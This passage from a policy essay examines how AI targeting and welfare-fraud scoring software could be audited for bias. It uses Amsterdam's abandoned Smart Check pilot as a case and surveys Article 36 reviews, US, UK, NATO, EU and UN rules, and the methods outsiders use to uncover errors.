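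To correct the model, the designers reweighted the training data. Among the cases labelled as worth investigating, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and they did the reverse among the other cases. After retraining, the gap by nationality almost vanished, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse found problems that the city's own tests did not cover. The gap in the false discovery rate grew, and the model, which already wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, became even more skewed against them. The city had not looked at whether applicants had children.

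In the summer of 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and it was hardly better at picking out the right ones. The bias had also reversed, so that women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official for social affairs, stopped the project, which had cost about €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

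Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra flags but not the change in who received them. Chance may have played a part. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of men, and its rate for women was 22 per cent higher, it would have wrongly flagged 18.3 per cent of women. By the formula above, reliably detecting that gap takes about 2,000 men and 2,000 women, more than twice as many people as the pilot included. But the city could not show that the gap was due to chance. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said it could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and wanted about another year of testing.

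The published accounts also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. The joint article reports that they did, while Lighthouse's technical account states that the model replaced them entirely, so the city could no longer compare its results with theirs. An army that tested its software without acting on the output would have to keep people assessing the same cases until the trial ended.

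Amsterdam could test its software more easily and safely than an army could. Its investigators could check bank statements and talk to applicants, who could dispute the result, and a wrong flag usually meant an unpleasant investigation or a delayed payment. Even so, a correction that had passed the city's tests failed on new applicants in a live pilot. An army can't run such a pilot because the errors would kill people. It would have to run the corrected software on new people without acting on the results, and repeat this test each time its engineers changed the model.

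### Objections to auditing

Some critics of Smart Check thought the testing itself was a mistake. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, said the city had used every tool of responsible AI and still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". The Participation Council, a committee that included benefit recipients, told the city to stop in March 2022. It argued that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. On this view, an audit makes a wrongful practice look respectable. The worry is greater for strikes, since software could have equal error rates for every group and still select people whom the law protects.

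Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics, although the pilot contradicted this. Armies could likewise keep citing a good test result after use in the field had contradicted it. Viveros Álvarez (2024) warns in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that an advertised success rate can mislead because some systems keep learning and their error rates change.

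An audit can't make an unlawful attack lawful, so lawyers must first decide whether the army may use such software, and for what. That is one reason to begin the audit with the labels. If the files show that the software is meant to find clerks or firefighters, the audit should end there, without measuring whether it finds them equally well in every district. The objection is right about any audit that can only lead to improvements. Amsterdam's audit led to the end of the project only because someone with the power to stop it did so.

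Stopping the software may not remove the bias. Amsterdam dropped Smart Check and went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". An army that goes back to analysts whose errors it has never counted may also keep a bias, so testers should measure the analysts' errors too.

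A more practical objection is that war changes too quickly for earlier tests to remain valid. People flee, swap phones and lose their jobs. Viveros Álvarez gives the example of a system that might treat all ambulances as targets after fighters misuse one. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which deals with defence, acknowledges that testers may need more data than anyone can collect and can't test every condition. The computer scientist Hilde Weerts told Cursor, in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, that one can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred.

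Smart Check supports part of this. Its bias reversed between one set of applications and another, even in a peaceful city, but the first bias was found before it had harmed anyone. An audit is therefore more reliable for rejecting software than for approving it. If a system wrongly flags 8 per cent of civilians in one district during a calm month, there is little reason to expect it to treat them fairly under bombardment. A good result should no longer be relied on once the population, the threshold or the model changes.

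Continuous monitoring could help, but it can't easily replace an audit before use. Roy and colleagues also tested an alarm meant to sound when the gap between groups grew. How often it gave false alarms or missed changes depended mostly on which artificial population they had generated, and much less on the disease. An alarm adjusted to one population therefore didn't work reliably on another. An army that adjusted its alarm before an evacuation might have to adjust it again afterwards, using data it had only just begun to collect.

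The most uncomfortable objection is that counting errors by ethnicity requires data on people's ethnicity, and a list of residents by ethnic group is dangerous for an army to hold. Officers could use it to choose targets, and so could anyone who captured or stole it. Surnames, addresses and contacts already reveal much of this information, but a finished list would be much easier to misuse.

Testers can avoid giving the army such a list. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing its records of individual applicants, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the data and returned only totals. In war, an outside body could instead hold the group labels while the army supplied scores under code numbers. Such arrangements depend on trust. Lighthouse could not rule out false figures, although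 it saw no sign of them, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Other methods avoid definite labels. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system at LinkedIn that estimates the probability that a member belongs to each ethnic group and adds up the probabilities instead of assigning anyone to a group. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) recommends deliberately poor guesses, which can still measure unfairness while protecting individuals' privacy. But the ranges that Kallus and colleagues calculate tend to be wider when the guesses are poorer, so more privacy usually means less certainty about the gap.

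Testers need less evidence to detect a larger gap. They would need accurate labels for tens of thousands of people to distinguish a rate of 0.1 per cent from 0.2 per cent. But to discover what is happening in the market quarter, they would need only totals by district, which the army already has.

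## Who would carry out the audit

Even when an army has the totals for such a comparison, someone has to order it and see the result. Published American, British and NATO rules mention testing, and some mention bias, but none appears to require an army to count a target-generation system's wrong flags by ethnic group or district before using the system.

### The legal review of new weapons

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The state's own officials do the review and don't have to publish it. The article doesn't specify a method, and few states have announced a standing procedure. The United States and Israel never ratified the Protocol, although Pentagon rules require legal reviews of weapons.

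Such a review could cover much of what an audit would. Human Rights Watch considers these reviews an important way to learn how a system will behave in use. In Idris's town, the reviewers could ask for the civilian false positive rate in each district. They could then approve the software on condition that officers never set the threshold below 80 and that an analyst spends an hour on every flag from the market quarter. In a 2006 guide, the ICRC also asks states to review a weapon again after modifying it. For software, that could mean a new review whenever engineers retrain the model.

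Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets. A 2009 Harvard manual on air and missile warfare defines means of warfare as weapons, weapon systems or platforms used for attack. On this narrow reading, a list of names from the software is intelligence, like an informant's report. Lawyers have already reviewed the bomb, and a commander decides where to drop it. If Article 36 covered everything that informs an attack, lawyers would have to review weather forecasts too.

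Supporters of a broader reading judge the software by what it does. A missile's seeker that picks one vehicle out of several counts as part of the weapon. A program that picks one man out of 100,000 has a similar effect when the officer who approves the name spends 20 seconds on it. Dorsey and Bo criticise the assumption that decision-support systems merely assist people, and urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, published by CSIS, an American think tank that wants the military to rely more on such software, would treat the chain from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right.

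Even if a scoring program is not a means of warfare, the way an army uses it can be a new method. Going from targeting a few dozen named commanders to marking tens of thousands of people, as Abraham's sources said the Israeli army did, changes how an army fights. Reviewing the method means examining how analysts use the program. They could use it as an index and investigate every name, or they could approve every name, in which case the program chooses the targets. A review of the code would not show which they will do, so reviewers need to know how much time each analyst will have for each name.

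### American rules after 2025

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before anyone uses it in operations. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026) that the deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. They also cite a Congressional Research Service analyst who notes that the phrase about human judgment does not require manual control. A person may assess the surroundings and release a weapon that then operates alone.

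The directive covers functions in weapon systems. Maven presents a possible target to an officer, who then orders a separate aircraft to attack it, so Maven seems to fall largely outside the directive. The Pentagon has not publicly clarified such cases. In 2023 a spokesperson told reporters that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

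On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text appears to be public. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to tighten its definitions in the update, because people routinely confuse the categories. Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what would prevent decision-support software's recommendations from causing friendly fire, and which civilian-protection staff were working on the software's risks.

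The same June 2026 memorandum also changed the rules on bias. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI, including a commitment to take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. In 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, with a framework directing agencies to test high-impact AI under realistic conditions and look for harmful bias. The 2026 memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. It orders rigorous testing, and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods to the White House, which reviews them before any publication. But the only bias it mentions is "ideological bias". It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure", so software that wrongly flags one district's civilians at twenty times the usual rate could count as reliable if equal treatment was not a requirement.

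Congress has kept a few obligations in place. The defence act for 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, which must cover testing and compliance with ethical principles. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the framework isn't due until June 2027 and that the Pentagon has until January 2028, 22 months after the first strikes on Iran, to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Maven almost certainly qualifies, but a program that 30 analysts use to score a whole population would not. The act also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver of Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, in an unclassified document that explains the reason.

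The offices that would carry out the audit have shrunk. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that the armed services would not be the only judges of their own weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth cut it roughly in half, to 46 people, and the budget request for 2027 would reduce its funding by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon had also built up a civilian-protection staff after 2022, partly in response to the Kabul strike, and set up a centre that Congress then wrote into law. Turse has reported deep cuts there. The civilian-protection staff were best placed to notice when a trait used to identify militants is also common among people who repair phones.

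In a January 2026 AI strategy memo on the department's priorities, Hegseth used the phrase "speed wins" and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". This view is defensible if the alternative is losing a war, but the memo gives no figures for either risk, and an army that doesn't test its software can't measure the risk of imperfect alignment.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter approach in June 2026, with Republican support. Its draft of the next defence act would make the Pentagon keep records of target-selection data and logic, and collect reports of failures and near misses. The records would be the most useful part for an audit, because testers could use them to reconstruct why a system had flagged someone. The draft also assigns realistic testing to the office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut. The House committee's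 version leaves more to the Pentagon. In July, Liang considered the Senate text's path through Congress uncertain.

### Israel, Britain, NATO and the European Union

The IDF has published a summary of its targeting procedure but no test of the software that proposes the targets, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has counted the software's errors by demographic group.

Britain has ratified the Protocol and reviews new weapons under Article 36. Its military rules for AI, in force since November 2024, call for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A 2022 policy paper goes further, directing those responsible for AI systems to mitigate unintended bias proactively. The army has nonetheless moved quickly, signing contracts for Asgard, a digital targeting system, in January 2025 and using a prototype in a NATO exercise in Estonia about four months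 later. The defence ministry presented Asgard as a way to cut targeting from hours or days to minutes. A person still takes part in the decision, but the ministry has published no error rates.

In its 2021 AI principles, NATO promised to take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in software and data sets. NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System in 2025, but it can't conduct a legal review on behalf of its members. Each state remains responsible for its own review, so two members using the same software can reach different conclusions, or one can skip the review.

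The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training data for possible biases, but Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The drafters reasoned that national security is the member states' responsibility and that international law is the better framework for war. The Act could therefore require a company to examine facial recognition software for bias before selling it to a police force, but not require this for a version it sells only to armies.

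### The United Nations and the calls for a ban

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024 and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution, in December 2025, set up informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to organisations as well as states. These exchanges cannot adopt binding rules, but they are one of the few international forums where decision-support software is on the agenda, since the older Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons.

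In Geneva, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states agree on rules and guarantees. It argues that armies adopt these systems faster than anyone can test them. Testers can verify conventional software with formal methods, but for systems that output probabilities they rely mainly on simulations and trials, which show only some of the ways a system fails. Data from one war may also be a poor test for the next, which could limit the usefulness of the battlefield data that Ukraine decided in March 2026 to open to allies for their AI models.

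The ICRC has proposed a narrower ban. Since 2021 it has called for a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons designed to attack people, as well as those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons. The ban wouldn't cover Lavender, because a person approves each attack.

SIPRI researchers Bruun and Bo prefer conditions on use. In *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), they consider it nearly impossible to remove every bias, and recommend representative data and several layers of checking. They are also concerned about civilians whom software fails to detect. If the training data include few people in wheelchairs, a program that estimates how many civilians are near a target may not count wheelchair users. Bruun and Bo acknowledge that an army has to watch a population more closely to collect more representative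 data. They would permit autonomous weapons only for uses that don't depend on judging human activity, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects away from civilians.

That last distinction would also make sense for recommendations. Tanks look the same in any district, and testers can photograph thousands of them. Nobody can assemble a comparable set of confirmed fighters and civilians, which makes software that scores people from phone records the strongest candidate for a ban. Human Rights Watch's moratorium would cover both kinds of software, but its effect would depend on how the word "basis" is interpreted. The IDF already maintains that no tool is the sole basis for a target, so it could claim to comply without changing anything. A ban would also bring back the errors of unaided analysts.

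### The case for national review

The United States, Russia and Israel have argued in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons that existing law, which states apply through their own procedures, is sufficient. There are good reasons to leave audits to national armies. Only they have the data and know how their officers will use a system. Secrecy protects their reputations, but it also helps keep the software accurate. If an army published the signs its software uses to identify fighters, such as frequent changes of handset, fighters would avoid them, while phone repairers would carry on as before. The software would then flag fewer fighters and just as many civilians.

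The White House memorandum adds that AI can make operations more precise and spare civilians, and that America's rivals use it with little regard for human oversight. On this view, international limits would constrain only the militaries that are already careful.

Secrecy is a good reason to withhold features and thresholds, but a much weaker reason to withhold results. A state could let cleared inspectors see everything and publish only the smallest gap between groups that their test could have detected and whether they found one. The concern that rivals would ignore a treaty may justify refusing to sign one. It doesn't justify an army not knowing its own error rates, since learning that five out of six flags in one district are wrong would not put the army at a disadvantage. The main weakness of national review is that the reviewers work for the people who want the software. An independent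 testing office would address this problem better than a treaty, but only if it has the staff to do the tests.

### What outsiders can find out

Without access to the software, outsiders have relied mostly on leaks. The SKYNET slides let statisticians criticise the NSA's test, and the officers Abraham interviewed described training labels and threshold changes. But a leak contains only what one person could copy or remember at one time, and no public leak breaks down errors by demographic group. Leakers also risk prison. Daniel Hale, a former US Air Force analyst, was sentenced to 45 months in 2021 for disclosing documents about drone warfare.

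Getting records through the courts is slower. The New York Times sued the Pentagon under freedom of information law and obtained more than 1,300 of its assessments of reported civilian casualties, which Azmat Khan used in her investigation. The assessments show how the military explained its mistakes internally, but they cover only strikes where someone had reported such casualties.

Casualty records could reveal a pattern across a whole campaign. If the army in Idris's town killed everyone it flagged, 30 per cent of the targets would come from the market quarter, which has 8 per cent of the adults. A local group with a list of the dead and a census could find this without seeing the classifier's scores. Occupations may be easier to compare, because employers and unions know how many people they employ or represent. Such comparisons can't establish why a gap exists. More fighters may live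 in the quarter, its houses may be more crowded, and reporters die in wars partly because they travel to the fighting. The comparisons also can't separate the software's effect from other causes, as Airwars found in Somalia.

Suppliers can see information that reporters and local groups can't. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, and that intelligence officers had used them to help choose targets. In September, Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It said it had found evidence for parts of the reporting in its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. Such records show how much storage a customer uses, where it is and which AI services it has bought,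 but not whom a program flagged or how often it was wrong. Disabling the services also had limited effect, since the Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

Terms of use can also fail to cover the problem. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon blacklisted it as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Neither safeguard covered software that suggests targets for a person to approve, which is close to Claude's reported role in Maven.

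The June memorandum narrows this route further by telling agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A company that cut off an American unit as Microsoft cut off the Israeli one would risk losing its government business.
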